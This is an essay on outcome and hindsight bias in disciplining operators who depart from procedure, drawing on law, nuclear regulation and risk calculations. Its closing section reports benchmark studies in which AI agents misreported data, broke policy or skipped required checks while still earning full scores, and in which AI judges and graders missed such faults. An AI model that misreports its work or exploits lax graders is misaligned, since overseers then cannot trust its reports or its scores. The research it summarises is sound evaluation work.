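Hiding the extent of the damage reduced the share who found against the city from 95 to 54 per cent, a much larger reduction than any instruction has produced with this case. Groebe concludes that the split trial eliminated hindsight bias, because 54 per cent was not significantly different from 41 per cent. This conclusion is too strong, because the 13-point difference could be real and the test too small to confirm it.

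The split trial may have reduced outcome bias rather than hindsight bias. The three groups did not differ significantly in how likely they thought a flood had been, but the jurors who heard about all the damage seem to have judged the city more harshly for much the same risk.

Jurors in a split trial still know that something went wrong, because otherwise there would be no trial, and they can imagine what happened. In a second study, Groebe had some jurors read about a minor flood and then write about the most likely damage to the bakery. Others read about the severe floods in Nashville and wrote about the worst possible damage. None learned what had happened to the bakery, yet 52 per cent of the first group and 76 per cent of the second held the city liable.

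A disciplinary panel that meets only after accidents will know that the outcome was bad, however carefully someone edits its files. A plant could also send the panel departures from procedure that ended well, so that the panel couldn't infer the outcome from receiving a file. A panel would also be easier to blind than a jury. Conklin points out that an injured plaintiff may have to testify in the first part of a split trial, perhaps in a wheelchair, and that some witnesses may have to appear twice. A panel can usually work from recordings and written statements.

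### Reason's decision tree

Many organisations do not hide anything from the reviewer and rely instead on a fixed series of questions. The best-known series is the culpability decision tree in Reason (1997), *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents*. In the airline version that Cromie presents, the reviewer works through it roughly as follows:

1. Did the person intend both the action and its consequences? If so, the case is one of sabotage or malicious damage.
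2. Had the person taken an unauthorised substance? If so, a medical condition may count as mitigation.
3. Did the person knowingly violate safe operating procedures? If so, the reviewer asks whether the procedures were available, workable, intelligible and correct. If they were, the act is a possible reckless violation. If not, it is a "system-induced" violation, for which the organisation bears more of the blame.
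4. If there was no knowing violation, could the person's peers have made the same or a similar error in the circumstances? This is the substitution test. If they could not, the reviewer checks whether poor training, poor selection or inexperience explains the error before considering blame.
5. If the peers could have made the error, does the person have a history of unsafe acts? The error is blameless either way, but a history may call for training or counselling.

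The valve operator opened the valve on purpose, did not intend any damage, was sober and knew the rule. The verdict then depends on whether the procedure was workable and correct, where the tree has the same weakness as Reason's classification of violations. The violation counts as system-induced if the pressure really was climbing and possibly reckless if the gauge had stuck, so the manager's two reactions can become two official findings. A reviewer can avoid this by judging the procedure on what the operator could see, but the wording doesn't require it. The Finnish transport regulator's version, Traficom's *Decision making chart*, uses the word "appropriate", which leaves the same gap.

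The operator also never reaches the substitution test, because the tree applies it only to people who did not knowingly break a rule. Yet the reviewer needs other operators' views on whether they would have waited. Later versions arrange the questions differently. Network Rail's *A guide to using the Fair Culture Flowchart* has four tests in sequence, for deliberate harm, foresight, substitution and personal history.

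The substitution test also varies in strictness. In Cromie's version, peers say whether they could possibly have made the error, and an honest person could say yes to almost any error. EPUT, an English health service trust, uses the stricter question of whether others with comparable experience and qualifications would behave in the same way. Vietnam Airlines specifies that the imagined substitute is equally motivated, competent and qualified. Whatever the wording, knowing the outcome may affect peers' answers, as it did when people estimated how many others would have gone ahead with the heart operation.

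The outcome can influence the result before the first question is asked, by determining which operators are assessed. SAFTENG's *Eliminating Latent Organizational Weaknesses*, which adapts Reason's tree, instructs users to begin by assuming that the action contributed to an accident or a serious near miss. An operator whose departure, by luck, led to neither is therefore never assessed with the tree.

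The outcome can also influence which facts the reviewer collects and how they sound. Cromie describes culpability as the product of a social process in which people frame an incident as possibly blameworthy, then gather, record and interpret information and use it as grounds for discipline. One example is the 2013 train crash near Santiago de Compostela in Spain. Four days after the crash, the driver faced 79 counts of homicide. He had been driving at twice the speed limit while on the phone, and had reportedly boasted about driving fast. But the speeds he boasted of were normal on the high-speed sections, and the person on the phone was the railway's inspector for the line. The last call took 1 minute and 42 seconds, during which the train covered more than 5.5 kilometres. The driver may still have been at fault, but a reviewer who had only the first set of facts would answer the tree's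 questions very differently from one who had both.

Britain's National Patient Safety Agency, in *The Incident Decision Tree*, offered its version as a way for managers to reach fair and consistent decisions, at a time when the usual first response to an incident was to suspend the staff involved. Replacing automatic suspension with a set of questions is probably an improvement even if the answers vary. A plant could easily test whether a tree makes decisions consistent by giving several reviewers the valve case, half with each ending, and comparing where they end up in the tree. Disagreement among reviewers given the same ending would show that the questions are too vague, and a difference between the two halves would show that the ending still affects the judgement. Cromie and Bott found that staff at different sites started from different levels of discipline, which is some reason to expect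 disagreement.

### Judging conduct first and the outcome second

The main objection to hiding the outcome is that the outcome can be a clue to what the operator knew when deciding, which Baron and Hershey call actor information. A panel that never learns that the gauge stuck may not think to ask whether the operator had seen it stick before.

A panel can avoid most of this loss by reviewing the case in two stages. It first judges the conduct without knowing the outcome, and writes down its verdict, its reasons and any facts it is unsure about. It then learns the outcome and asks what this might reveal about what the operator saw, knew or did. It may change the verdict only if it finds evidence about one of these. Network Rail's guide already allows investigators to work through the flowchart again when new information emerges. Under a two-stage review, the outcome would be a reason to look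 for new information but would not count as new information itself.

Suppose the panel first decides that opening the valve was sound. It then learns that the gauge had stuck, asks about earlier trouble with it, and finds that a colleague had warned the operator that morning. The verdict should change, because the operator had a reason to distrust the gauge. It should change in the same way for an operator who ignored the warning and turned out to be right. If the panel finds no sign of earlier trouble, the first verdict stands.

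Sezer and colleagues come closest to testing this. In their last experiment, drawing attention to people's intentions before revealing the outcomes helped participants who were judging two people together to overcome the bias. That supports considering conduct first, but it doesn't show whether a panel that has committed to a verdict will revise it when it should or refuse out of pride.

The second stage can also bring the bias back if the panel searches harder after a failure. In the invented figures used earlier, 92 of 1,000 departures fail. Suppose a thorough search would find something against 30 per cent of operators, whether their departure failed or succeeded. A panel that searches only after failures will find about 28 of these operators and miss about 272. The facts it uses will all be true and relevant, but only unlucky operators will suffer for them. To prevent this, the plant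 could give a random sample of successful departures an equally thorough search.

The person who prepares the first-stage file may also know the outcome. That knowledge may affect which facts they include, as it affected which facts Fischhoff's students judged relevant. The plant can reduce this risk by deciding in advance which records go into every file.

If the search finds nothing and the operator's account is still doubtful, the outcome remains weak evidence about what happened in the control room, and the panel should state how much weight it gives that evidence. With the earlier figures, one failure leaves the probability of recklessness just below half. That may justify watching the operator's next few departures more closely, but it is not enough to find that this one was reckless.

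## Rules and calculations that judge a departure by what was known at the time

A panel that judges an operator's conduct before learning the outcome needs a standard. Some safety laws contain one, because their drafters accepted that operators would sometimes have to break the ordinary rules and tried to define those cases. A plant can also develop its own standard by comparing the risk of departing from a procedure with the risk of following it.

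### Laws that permit departures

US nuclear law, US aviation law and the international collision regulations for ships all allow departures in the face of danger. The nuclear rule is 10 CFR 50.54(x), and paragraph (y) requires approval for the departure. The aviation rule is 14 CFR 91.3, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*. Both are in the eCFR, the US government's online code of federal regulations. The rule for ships is Rule 2(b), which the US ocean agency, NOAA, reprints.

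| | Nuclear plant | Aircraft | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An emergency in which protecting public health and safety needs immediate action | An in-flight emergency requiring immediate action | Special circumstances that may make a departure necessary to avoid immediate danger |
| Who may authorise it | At least a licensed senior operator, before the action | The pilot in command | The rule names nobody |
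| Standard | The action is reasonable, and no permitted action that gives adequate or equivalent protection is immediately apparent | The pilot deviates only as far as the emergency requires | The departure is necessary, with due regard to all dangers |
| Reporting duty | The plant notifies the regulator as soon as practical, and within an hour | The pilot sends a written report if the regulator asks for one | None in the rule |

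The one-hour limit comes from a separate reporting rule, also in the eCFR. A newer set of US reactor rules, Part 53, keeps the same limit. Drone pilots have almost the same permission as pilots on board.

Small differences in wording affect how much room the rules leave for hindsight. Under the nuclear rule, a permitted alternative counts against the operator only if it was "immediately apparent", so a safe solution that engineers find a week later is irrelevant. The other two rules refer to what the emergency "required" and what was "necessary", which could mean what seemed necessary at the time or what turned out to be necessary. The second reading would protect only the lucky valve operator, which is also the weakness of Reason's decision tree. Adding "as it reasonably appeared at the time" would remove the ambiguity.

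The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, addressed this problem when it proposed the nuclear rule in 1982. Until then, its regulations had never allowed a plant to depart from its licence, so plants were reluctant to do so. The NRC gave an example from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Operators there needed to shut off the accumulators, tanks that use pressurised nitrogen to push water into the reactor, before the nitrogen got into the core. Nobody had foreseen this need when licensing the plant, and the technical specifications (the detailed operating limits in the licence) prohibited shutting them off.

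Under the proposal, the NRC might disagree afterwards with a plant's action, but would penalise the plant only if the action was "unreasonable considering all the relevant circumstances". This separates mistaken decisions from culpable ones. But the proposal also acknowledged that it gave plants little guidance on when they could depart, and gave NRC staff no standards for deciding when to take enforcement action.

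The nuclear rule is also stricter than a comparison of risks. If following the licence gives adequate protection, operators may not depart from it just because another action looks slightly safer. Under a similar rule, a valve operator would have to show both that waiting for the second gauge was riskier than opening the valve and that waiting gave inadequate protection.

Plants have disagreed about who can approve a departure. Commissioner Victor Gilinsky argued in 1982 that a senior reactor operator should decide, because ordinary reactor operators were not trained on the reasons behind the technical specifications. In 2004 NRC staff approved an industry template under which even a plant's emergency director needed a licensed senior operator's approval. Some people in the industry thought this contradicted the NRC's earlier position. The NRC replied in a proposed clarification, *When Licensees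 Depart from a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008), that a more senior manager could decide without holding a licence or consulting anyone who did. This keeps the chain of command clear, but it doesn't address Gilinsky's concern, because an unlicensed manager may not know why a limit exists either.

The maritime collision regulations contain a version of the double bind. Under Rule 2(a), the regulations do not excuse a crew for failing to comply with them, or for neglecting a precaution required by good seamanship or the special circumstances. A captain can therefore be at fault for breaking a rule or for sticking to it. In *General Prudential Rule (ColRegs/ Inland 2(b)*, Austin traces the exception in Rule 2(b) to 1864 and finds it almost unchanged.

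The scope of Rule 2 remains unsettled despite its long history. In *Crowley Marine v. Maritrans*, a collision case that reached a federal appeal court in 2006, two vessels were manoeuvring by agreement. According to the appeal opinion on Justia, the trial court relied on Rule 2 to find that the rules on avoiding collisions and on overtaking did not apply to them. That reading is hard to reconcile with the text, because an agreed manoeuvre is not an immediate danger. It also lets a court decide that a rule did not apply without asking whether the crew had good reason to break it.

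Maritrans also argued that Crowley should have investigated a captain's history of alcoholism and poor health, which seemed to be connected to a brief loss of awareness around the time of the collision. In an ex ante judgement, such a history can count against an employer, much as an unread shift log counts against the valve operator, but only if the employer had reason to investigate before the voyage. A medical history can look much more alarming after a collision than before.

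### Laws that judge the conduct afterwards

Other laws set out how a judge should assess a departure afterwards, rather than permitting it in advance. The best-known example is the US Supreme Court's decision in *Graham v. Connor* (1989). Graham, who was diabetic, felt an insulin reaction coming on and asked a friend to drive him to a shop for orange juice. He saw a queue, hurried out and asked the friend to take him elsewhere. Connor, a police officer, found this suspicious and followed the car. Officers injured Graham during the stop, and he turned out to have done nothing wrong in the shop.

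In Graham v. Connor, the US Supreme Court ruled that judges must assess force from the perspective of a reasonable officer at the scene, without hindsight. The Court did not decide whether the officers had used too much force, but sent the case back to be reconsidered under this standard, according to FindLaw. Graham's innocence could not count against Officer Connor unless a reasonable officer would have recognised it at the time.

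FLETC, which trains US federal law enforcement officers, explains that the test is whether a reasonable officer could have believed Graham was a shoplifter, and that Connor's own belief is irrelevant. For the valve operator, the equivalent question would be what the gauge reading and the shift log supported, however certain the operator felt.

A standard can exclude hindsight and still be unclear. Chang (2022), in *Who Is the Reasonable Police Officer?*, reports criticism that the test is vague, hard for courts to apply and too deferential to the police. *Rethinking Hindsight* argues that most courts have misread the decision and should adopt the broader reading of two federal appeal courts, the Ninth and Tenth Circuits. A rule against hindsight limits which facts the judge may consider, but the judge still has to decide how much risk was reasonable on those facts. A panel that is lenient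 about risk will clear too many people, even if it judges them without regard to outcomes.

In European aviation law, *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) defines a just culture in much the same words as Eurocontrol does, and does not protect gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. The definition does not mention the outcome. However, read literally, the exclusion of wilful violations would deny protection to anyone who breaks a rule on purpose for a good reason, including the valve operator in both endings.

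A later article describes more narrowly when staff lose protection. imibo's *European Union Regulations* quotes it as covering either wilful misconduct or a severe and obvious disregard of an obvious risk, together with a profound failure to take the care that was evidently needed. In the second case, the conduct must also have caused foreseeable damage or seriously compromised safety. Because damage is not required, an extremely careless pilot who harms nobody can still lose protection. The article may also leave room for a sound departure in an emergency, because choosing the smaller of two risks is not disregarding risk.

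A European declaration on just culture, available on the website of the EU's railway agency (ERA, 2022), is more explicit. It says organisations should assess individuals on their experience and training, "not on the outcome of an event". It also recognises that bad events often prompt the analysis, and says organisations should record good conduct too.

### The break-even point in the valve case

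None of these laws gives a number for how sure an operator must be. For the valve case, a simple calculation can supply one. Suppose that following the procedure carries a 10 per cent risk of damage. Opening the valve at once carries a 4 per cent risk if the operator is right that the pressure is high, and a 40 per cent risk if the operator is wrong. These figures are invented, and for now all damage counts as equally bad. If q is the probability that the operator's diagnosis is right, given the evidence in the control room, then:

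risk of opening = 0.04q + 0.40(1 − q) = 0.40 − 0.36q

Opening the valve is better when this is below 0.10:

0.40 − 0.36q < 0.10, so q > 0.30 / 0.36 ≈ 83%

The operator therefore needs to be at least 83 per cent sure, and the evidence has to justify that confidence.

| Probability that the diagnosis is right | Risk if the operator opens at once | Damage in 1,000 openings | Damage in 1,000 cases of waiting |
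|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5.8% | 58 | 100 |
| 90% | 7.6% | 76 | 100 |
| 83.3% | 10% | 100 | 100 |
| 70% | 14.8% | 148 | 100 |
| 50% | 22% | 220 | 100 |

At 95 per cent, opening the valve is clearly the better choice, but 58 of 1,000 such decisions still end in damage. The operator misdiagnosed the problem in 20 of those cases, and in the other 38 the diagnosis was right but something else went wrong. A manager who disciplines every operator whose departure fails would punish all 58, although each chose the safer option. At 50 per cent, opening the valve is a bad decision because it more than doubles the risk, yet 780 of 1,000 such decisions end well. The panel compares the evidence with the break-even point, so it does not have to infer anything from the failure, unlike in the earlier calculation about recklessness.

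The threshold depends heavily on how bad each kind of damage is. If the damage from waiting is three times as bad as the damage from opening, the 10 per cent risk of waiting counts as 30 per cent, and the operator needs to be only 28 per cent sure. The plant should therefore agree on how bad each kind of damage is before anything happens, because a broken vent line may seem worse after the event than it did before.

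A flat 10 per cent risk of waiting is also a simplification. Waiting does no harm if the gauge is stuck and the pressure is normal, so the risk of waiting should fall as the diagnosis becomes less likely. Suppose the risk is still 10 per cent when the operator is 95 per cent sure. The break-even point then rises from 83 to about 86 per cent, which makes little difference to a confident operator. But for an operator who is only 50 per cent sure, the risk of waiting falls to about 5 per cent, and opening the valve looks much worse than it does in the table.

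### Risk figures for events that did no harm

Since 1979 the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, has used calculations of this kind to estimate how close real reactor events came to core damage, meaning serious damage to the nuclear fuel. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* describes the method. For an event such as a loss of power, analysts calculate the conditional core damage probability, which is the chance of core damage given the event and any equipment that failed. They use a computer model of the plant to estimate the chance that the remaining defences would have failed too.

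In a much simplified example, suppose a plant loses its outside power supply. If the chance that all the backup generators fail is 1 in 1,000, and the chance that every other way of cooling the core then fails is 1 in 250, the conditional probability is:

1/1,000 × 1/250 = 1/250,000 = 4 × 10⁻⁶

The NRC calculated this same figure for a real event at the South Texas Project's Unit 1 reactor. On 24 July 2024, the reactor lost outside power and shut down automatically, and the emergency generators and backup water pumps started. Hunter (2025), in *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, gives a conditional core damage probability of 4 × 10⁻⁶. Although the core was not damaged, the NRC counted the event as a "precursor", its term for an event that carried a notable risk of core damage.

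When equipment was faulty but no such event occurred, analysts calculate how much the fault increased the probability of core damage while it lasted. The usual threshold for a precursor is one in a million (10⁻⁶). For events such as power losses, the threshold can be higher and varies by plant. A transformer fire at the Waterford plant in March 2024 had a higher core damage probability (6 × 10⁻⁶) than the South Texas event, but it was not a precursor because Waterford's threshold was 1.8 × 10⁻⁵.

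The NRC's analysts found 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, and two of them accounted for about 65 per cent of the total risk. If the NRC had judged these events only by whether they damaged a reactor core, it would have learned almost nothing about them and would have had no reason to give those two special attention.

The programme also assesses the risk of an event separately from fault. After an emergency generator failed at the Sequoyah plant, the NRC concluded that there had been no performance deficiency, its term for a failure by the plant to meet a standard. It still calculated the added risk as 1 × 10⁻⁵ for one reactor and 5 × 10⁻⁶ for the other, and counted both as precursors. At Watts Bar in May 2024, an operator mistakenly closed a valve on one of two cooling systems while the other was out of service for maintenance, and reopened it four minutes later. The NRC recorded a failure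 to follow procedures but rated its safety significance as very low.

A disciplinary panel could not simply copy the method, because the method counts faults that nobody knew about at the time. In the valve case, it would give a risk of 40 per cent if the gauge had stuck and 4 per cent if it had not. The operator could not tell whether the gauge had stuck, so neither figure is right for judging the operator. On the operator's evidence, the risk was 5.8 per cent either way. How long a fault lasts can also depend on luck. Two operators might close the same wrong valve through the same lapse, but one might notice after four minutes because a colleague happened to walk past, while the other notices the next day. The second lapse would add far more risk.

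The NRC's figures are therefore a good way to decide which harmless events deserve an inquiry. To judge the person, the panel has to redo the calculation using only what that person knew or should have known.

### Where the probabilities come from

A weakness of the valve calculation is that it relies on someone's estimate of 95 per cent, which may be made after the event. An operator facing discipline has good reason to remember being sure, while an investigator who has seen the broken vent line may think 70 per cent was more realistic. Because the break-even point lies between these figures, each can use the calculation to support the verdict they prefer.

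A record made before the outcome is known limits this on both sides. A few words on a recorded line are enough, such as "first gauge high and climbing, no faults in the log, opening now". The operator doesn't need to state a probability, because the panel can work out later how often such evidence is right. Under the nuclear rule, the operator can make this record when asking for the senior operator's approval, since the request has to include a reason. The one-hour report is useful too, but the result may already be known by then. A written report that an aviation regulator requests weeks later is more exposed to hindsight, since people misremember even their own predictions once they know what happened.

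Operators can fall into recording stock reasons, and supervisors may ignore the reasons, as audit supervisors did. Recorded reasons also show only what the operator noticed, so the panel still has to check the log for anything else the operator should have noticed.

Modest overconfidence can also turn a sound policy into a harmful one. If operators who say they are 95 per cent sure are right only 80 per cent of the time, their real risk in opening the valve is 11.2 per cent, slightly worse than waiting. The plant should therefore compare operators' diagnoses with what the instruments later showed, including on occasions when the operators followed the procedure.

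Even good records rarely justify a single figure. Suppose this type of gauge has shown a sudden high reading 20 times, and the pressure really was high in 19 of them. Those readings were right 95 per cent of the time, but a standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 75 to 99.9 per cent. The risk of opening the valve could then be from 4 to 13 per cent, so it could be lower or higher than the 10 per cent risk of waiting. With 190 correct readings out of 200, the interval narrows to about 91 to 97.6 per cent and the risk of opening to between 5 and 7 per cent, which is lower than the risk of waiting across the whole range.

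The departure was sound if the whole range favours departing and unsound if the whole range favours waiting. If the range includes the break-even point, the evidence does not show that either choice was wrong, and a panel should not blame the operator for either. A lenient panel could abuse this rule by making every range very wide, so the width should be based on the records.

In a new situation there may be no records. Nobody could have told the crew of United 232 how often pilots succeed in steering with the engines alone. The risk of following the procedure is also uncertain, because the procedure was written for a different situation. In the valve case, if the risk of waiting could be anywhere from 5 to 30 per cent, the confidence the operator needs ranges from 97 per cent down to 28 per cent, so a panel would have no basis for insisting on a single threshold.

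The calculation can still show that, with a range that wide, the decision depends more on how dangerous waiting looked than on exactly how sure the operator was about the gauge. The panel can then ask what the operator saw that made waiting look dangerous, and whether trying something would have ruled out other options. It may also be able to test the situation in a simulator, as investigators did for United 232. If none of this shows which choice was better given what the operator knew, the panel cannot tell, even if the result was bad.

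### The cost to people who rely on the rule

A departure that is right for the vessel can still be wrong for the plant, because other people plan their work around the procedure. A fitter might be working beside the vent line, relying on the valve to stay shut until the second gauge has responded. An operator who opens the valve early may scald the fitter even after judging the pressure correctly.

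The collision regulations depend on each ship being able to predict what the other will do. When two ships are on crossing courses, one must give way and the other must hold its course and speed. If the ship that should hold its course turns to avoid danger, it may turn into the path of the ship that is giving way. Bozzi (2024), in *With Eyes Open into the Jaws of Death*, writes that the rules allow such a departure only as a necessary and proportionate response to an immediate risk of collision, and that exceptions make it harder to keep the rules predictable.

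The NRC has also penalised departures that did little direct harm to safety. In one enforcement letter, it told a plant that its staff had a "mind set" of applying technical specifications in light of their own operational knowledge, which sometimes compromised compliance. It said the violation's actual safety significance was low, but treated it as significant because managers were involved and because complying with technical specifications was of "fundamental importance". The decisions were routine, and staff had time to ask the agency first. The NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion (NOEDs) for Operating Reactors and Gaseous Diffusion Plants* describes how a plant can ask the agency not to enforce a requirement in situations that are not emergencies.

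The valve calculation can include this cost as a charge added to the risk of departing. If c is the charge, measured in the same units as the risk of damage, opening the valve is better when:

0.40 − 0.36q + c < 0.10

With a charge of 2 percentage points, the operator needs to be about 89 per cent sure of the diagnosis instead of 83. At 95 per cent, the departure reduces the risk by 4.2 points, so it is worthwhile if the charge is smaller than 4.2 points. If the charge is more than 6 points, even an operator who is certain should wait.

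Part of the charge depends on how the operator departs. A warning over the loudspeaker gives the fitter a chance to move and may take only a few seconds. An operator who had time to warn the fitter and did not should receive a larger charge, whether or not anyone was standing by the vent line.

The effect on colleagues is harder to estimate, because they may copy a successful departure on much weaker evidence. At 50 per cent confidence, opening raises the risk by 12 points, from 10 to 22, so one such imitation cancels the benefit of almost three justified departures. If every three justified departures led, on average, to more than about one such imitation, the plant would be safer if nobody departed from procedure.

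This gives a plant a reason to be cautious about praising departures, but it would be unfair to hold the first operator responsible for all the harm from imitations, which the operator may have had no way to prevent. Managers can do more to prevent them by explaining what evidence justified the departure and why less would not have been enough. A manager who wants to punish a sound departure that failed can also easily misuse the concern about imitation, by saying that the departure undermined discipline and then ignoring the point when a similar one succeeds. To prevent this, the plant has to decide in advance how much to count the risk of imitation against a departure, and apply that decision whether the departure succeeds or fails.

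If the same justified departure keeps recurring, the plant can remove most of what counts against it by changing the procedure. The plant could tell operators to open the valve at once when the first gauge is climbing, the log shows no faults and they have given a warning. The fitter would then know to expect the valve to open, and an operator with weaker evidence would know to wait.

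## Judging departures by AI systems

A plant could put an AI agent in charge of the relief valve and give it the same written procedure as the human operator. If the agent opened the valve early, a manager judging the departure would again already know the outcome. But the agent would leave a much fuller record than a person does, and engineers could rerun it from the same point, which might make it easier to separate luck from conduct.

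### How people blame machines

People may respond differently to a machine's bad luck than to a person's. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, gave 513 people in the United States a story about Jarvis, who manages a farming company's potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Each participant read one of 12 versions, in which Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot with artificial intelligence, and either knew about the pollution or did not. In half of the versions, a dry season followed and many people nearby became seriously ill. In the other half, heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody's health suffered. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how much blame Jarvis deserved.

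What Jarvis knew mattered far more than anything else. Participants blamed the employee and the company more when harm occurred, but only if Jarvis had not known about the pollution. They blamed the robot less when harm occurred, which Stuart and Kneer call an "inverse outcome effect".

The interaction between the outcome and the kind of agent was small, with a partial eta squared of 0.040, compared with 0.219 for knowledge. Each version had only about 43 participants, and the result for the robot was barely statistically significant when the robot knew about the pollution (p = 0.047) and not significant otherwise (p = 0.078). The participants were judging an imaginary robot, years before AI agents were in common use. The reversal needs to be replicated with present-day agents before anyone relies on it.

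Stuart and Kneer favor the explanation that people who read about serious harm look for a human who is really responsible, and so partly excuse the robot. When nobody suffers, they don't need a culprit. People may also use blame to teach, and after a harm they may think the humans behind the machine are the ones who should learn. Or they may want to make an example of someone, which can deter other people but not other robots. All three explanations imply that people blame somebody else, but the questionnaire asked only about Jarvis.

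There is some reason to doubt that the blame moves to the nearest human. In an experiment reported in *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021), people judged someone who had delegated a task to either a machine or another person. They judged the delegator more leniently after a bad outcome if a machine had failed, but the choice made no difference after a good outcome. If managers and courts reacted the same way, a failed departure by the valve agent could bring less blame to both the agent and whoever put it in charge, though the manufacturer might still be blamed.

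According to *The AI Double Standard* (2024), people have blamed AI more than humans for accidents involving self-driving cars and for failing to intervene when doing so could have saved lives. The paper itself studies how people hold one AI's behaviour against other AIs. This can be reasonable for copies of the same model, which tend to act alike in the same situation, but it would be much less reasonable to blame one human operator for what a colleague did.

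### What a good result hides in an agent's record

An AI agent's trace is the recorded sequence of its messages, its calls to software tools and the results those tools return. Many tests of agents ignore the trace and score only the outcome. In τ²-bench, for example, agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telephone company. A run earns a perfect score if the database ends in the right state and the agent's final communication is correct, regardless of the steps the agent took.

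*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) used a language model to turn the agents' instructions into lists of rules and to check 424 traces against those rules. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, had a perfect score in 58 runs, 48 of which contained at least one violation.

Many of the violations were trivial. In 449 of the 723 recorded instances, the agent wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same message, which the instructions prohibited. In one perfect run, a customer asked the agent to cancel duplicate flight bookings. The agent cancelled the right ones, but combined text with a tool call four times. It also told her that her itinerary "now makes more sense", which broke a rule against subjective comments. The checker also faulted it for not looking up the bookings again afterwards. That step came from a plan the checker had generated for the task, so skipping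 it may have been imprudent without breaking any written instruction.

Other violations were serious. Seven times, a model called o4-mini changed customers' accounts without first verifying their identity. A count of runs with "at least one violation" gives these the same weight as a remark about an itinerary.

Unlike accident files, the traces cover every run, so they allow the comparison between good and bad outcomes that Dekker found missing from accident studies. The published totals imply roughly the following for Claude's 140 runs:

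| | Task failed | Task succeeded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one violation | 80 | 48 | 128 |
| No violation | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Total | 82 | 58 | 140 |

About 63 per cent of the runs with a violation failed, only slightly more than the 59 per cent of all runs that did. Violations appeared in nearly all the failed runs, but also in 83 per cent of the successful ones. An investigator who read only the failed runs would miss this and might conclude that the violations caused the failures. The runs without violations did much better, with ten of 12 succeeding, but the sample is small, and a long or difficult task gives an agent more chances both to break a rule and to fail.

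In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) looked for violations that matter more to the customer. They call a success "corrupt" if the agent broke the company's policy, misdescribed it, misreported data, claimed to have done something it had not, ignored the customer's stated wishes or left a question unanswered. On τ-bench, an earlier version of the same test, GPT-5 succeeded in 60 per cent of its airline runs, but only 44 per cent of the runs were successes with none of these faults. The researchers read the 32 GPT-5 successes that an AI judge had flagged and confirmed 30 of them. Reading only flagged runs can reveal false alarms, but not violations that the judge missed.

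In one of the worst cases, a customer with a delayed flight falsely claimed to be a Gold member. The agent looked up the account, which showed a regular membership, but transferred the customer to a human colleague with a note describing a "Gold member". The run earned full marks because the agent had looked up the account and had not changed the database. In real life, the colleague could have paid compensation because of the note. In four other cases, the agent passed a customer to a human without first answering a question. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their method disqualifies a run for any of these faults, whatever its severity, so not all 30 corrupt successes were dangerous.

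Scoring by outcome can also penalise sound conduct. In another run, a customer with a family emergency wanted to cancel or change a ticket, but the policy allowed neither. The agent refused, then offered a new booking, which the policy did allow. The customer accepted, and the run earned full marks only because the simulation ended before the agent could make the booking. The scoring rule treated any change to the database as a failure.

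Such flaws are common in that test. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the test's 50 airline tasks, including answer keys that contradicted the airline's policy. When they left out the flawed tasks, the share of tasks that an agent completed in all five attempts, averaged across 13 models, rose from 20.8 to 40.0 per cent.

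Kirgis and colleagues also consider the objection that "a win is a win" and that an agent that finds an unexpected shortcut has simply shown its ability. They reply that a test is meant to predict how the agent will behave elsewhere, where the shortcut may not work. In their data, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash were about equally reliable at completing tasks, but simulated customers were roughly four times as likely to persuade GPT-4 Turbo to break the policy, a difference an airline would miss if it compared only their scores.

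### What an AI reviewer needs to see

A company may have thousands of traces a day, far more than people can read, so developers use other AI models as judges. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) tested six such judges on agents working with a test version of a hospital's record system. Ghafouri made 416 faulty copies of 193 correct runs, each with one clinical error, such as a dose ten times too high or a missing laboratory check. The judges assessed originals and copies separately. The table shows how much more often they flagged a faulty copy than its original, for errors that did not change the agent's final answer. A judge that flagged everything would score zero on this measure.

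| What the judge saw | Extra flags for faulty copies (percentage points) | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −1 | 54% |
| The same, plus the agent's tool calls | 46 | 39% |
| The same, plus the record system's responses | 81 | 7% |
| The same, plus the agent's reasoning | 81 | 6% |

Judges who saw only the answer could not detect these errors, because the answer was the same in both versions. They still flagged more than half of the correct runs. Seeing the record system's responses made a large difference, because a judge needs to know what the agent saw as well as what it did.

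Seeing the agent's reasoning did not help the judges overall, and it reduced their detection of misreported clinical values by 18 points. A plausible explanation from the agent may have distracted them from the data. Reviewers should therefore probably compare the agent's actions with the evidence before reading its explanation.

The test's original grader, which uses fixed rules instead of an AI model, passed all 38 runs from which Ghafouri had deleted a required laboratory check. These runs resemble the case of a nurse who does not read the label and happens to pick up the right drug. The consequences could be worse for an AI agent, because developers also use automated judges to produce rewards in training. An agent trained with such a grader would lose no reward by skipping the check, and might learn to skip it to save a step. Stuart and Kneer worry about a similar effect if people's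 blame becomes a training signal, since a robot that receives less blame after doing harm might learn to prefer the riskier course.

### Whether AI reviewers ignore the outcome

Ghafouri's judges did not learn whether any patient came to harm, so the experiment could not show whether an outcome would have affected their judgments. The survey by Toubia and colleagues, which includes the heart operation, can be used to compare models with people. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) uses the survey's data to check whether several families of models reproduce classic human biases. But the models in such tests imitate particular people, which is a different task from reviewing a decision themselves.

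*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists "fallacy oversight" among the known biases of AI judges, in which a judge overlooks errors in the reasoning because the final result is correct. This resembles outcome bias but is not quite the same, because a correct result is usually some evidence that the reasoning was sound. To test for outcome bias, researchers have to let luck decide the result and tell the judge the odds.

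The evidence on hindsight is better. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment using 90 everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes. Models estimated how likely an outcome was without knowing what had happened. In separate sessions, they learned that the outcome had happened and were told to set this aside and predict from the situation alone.

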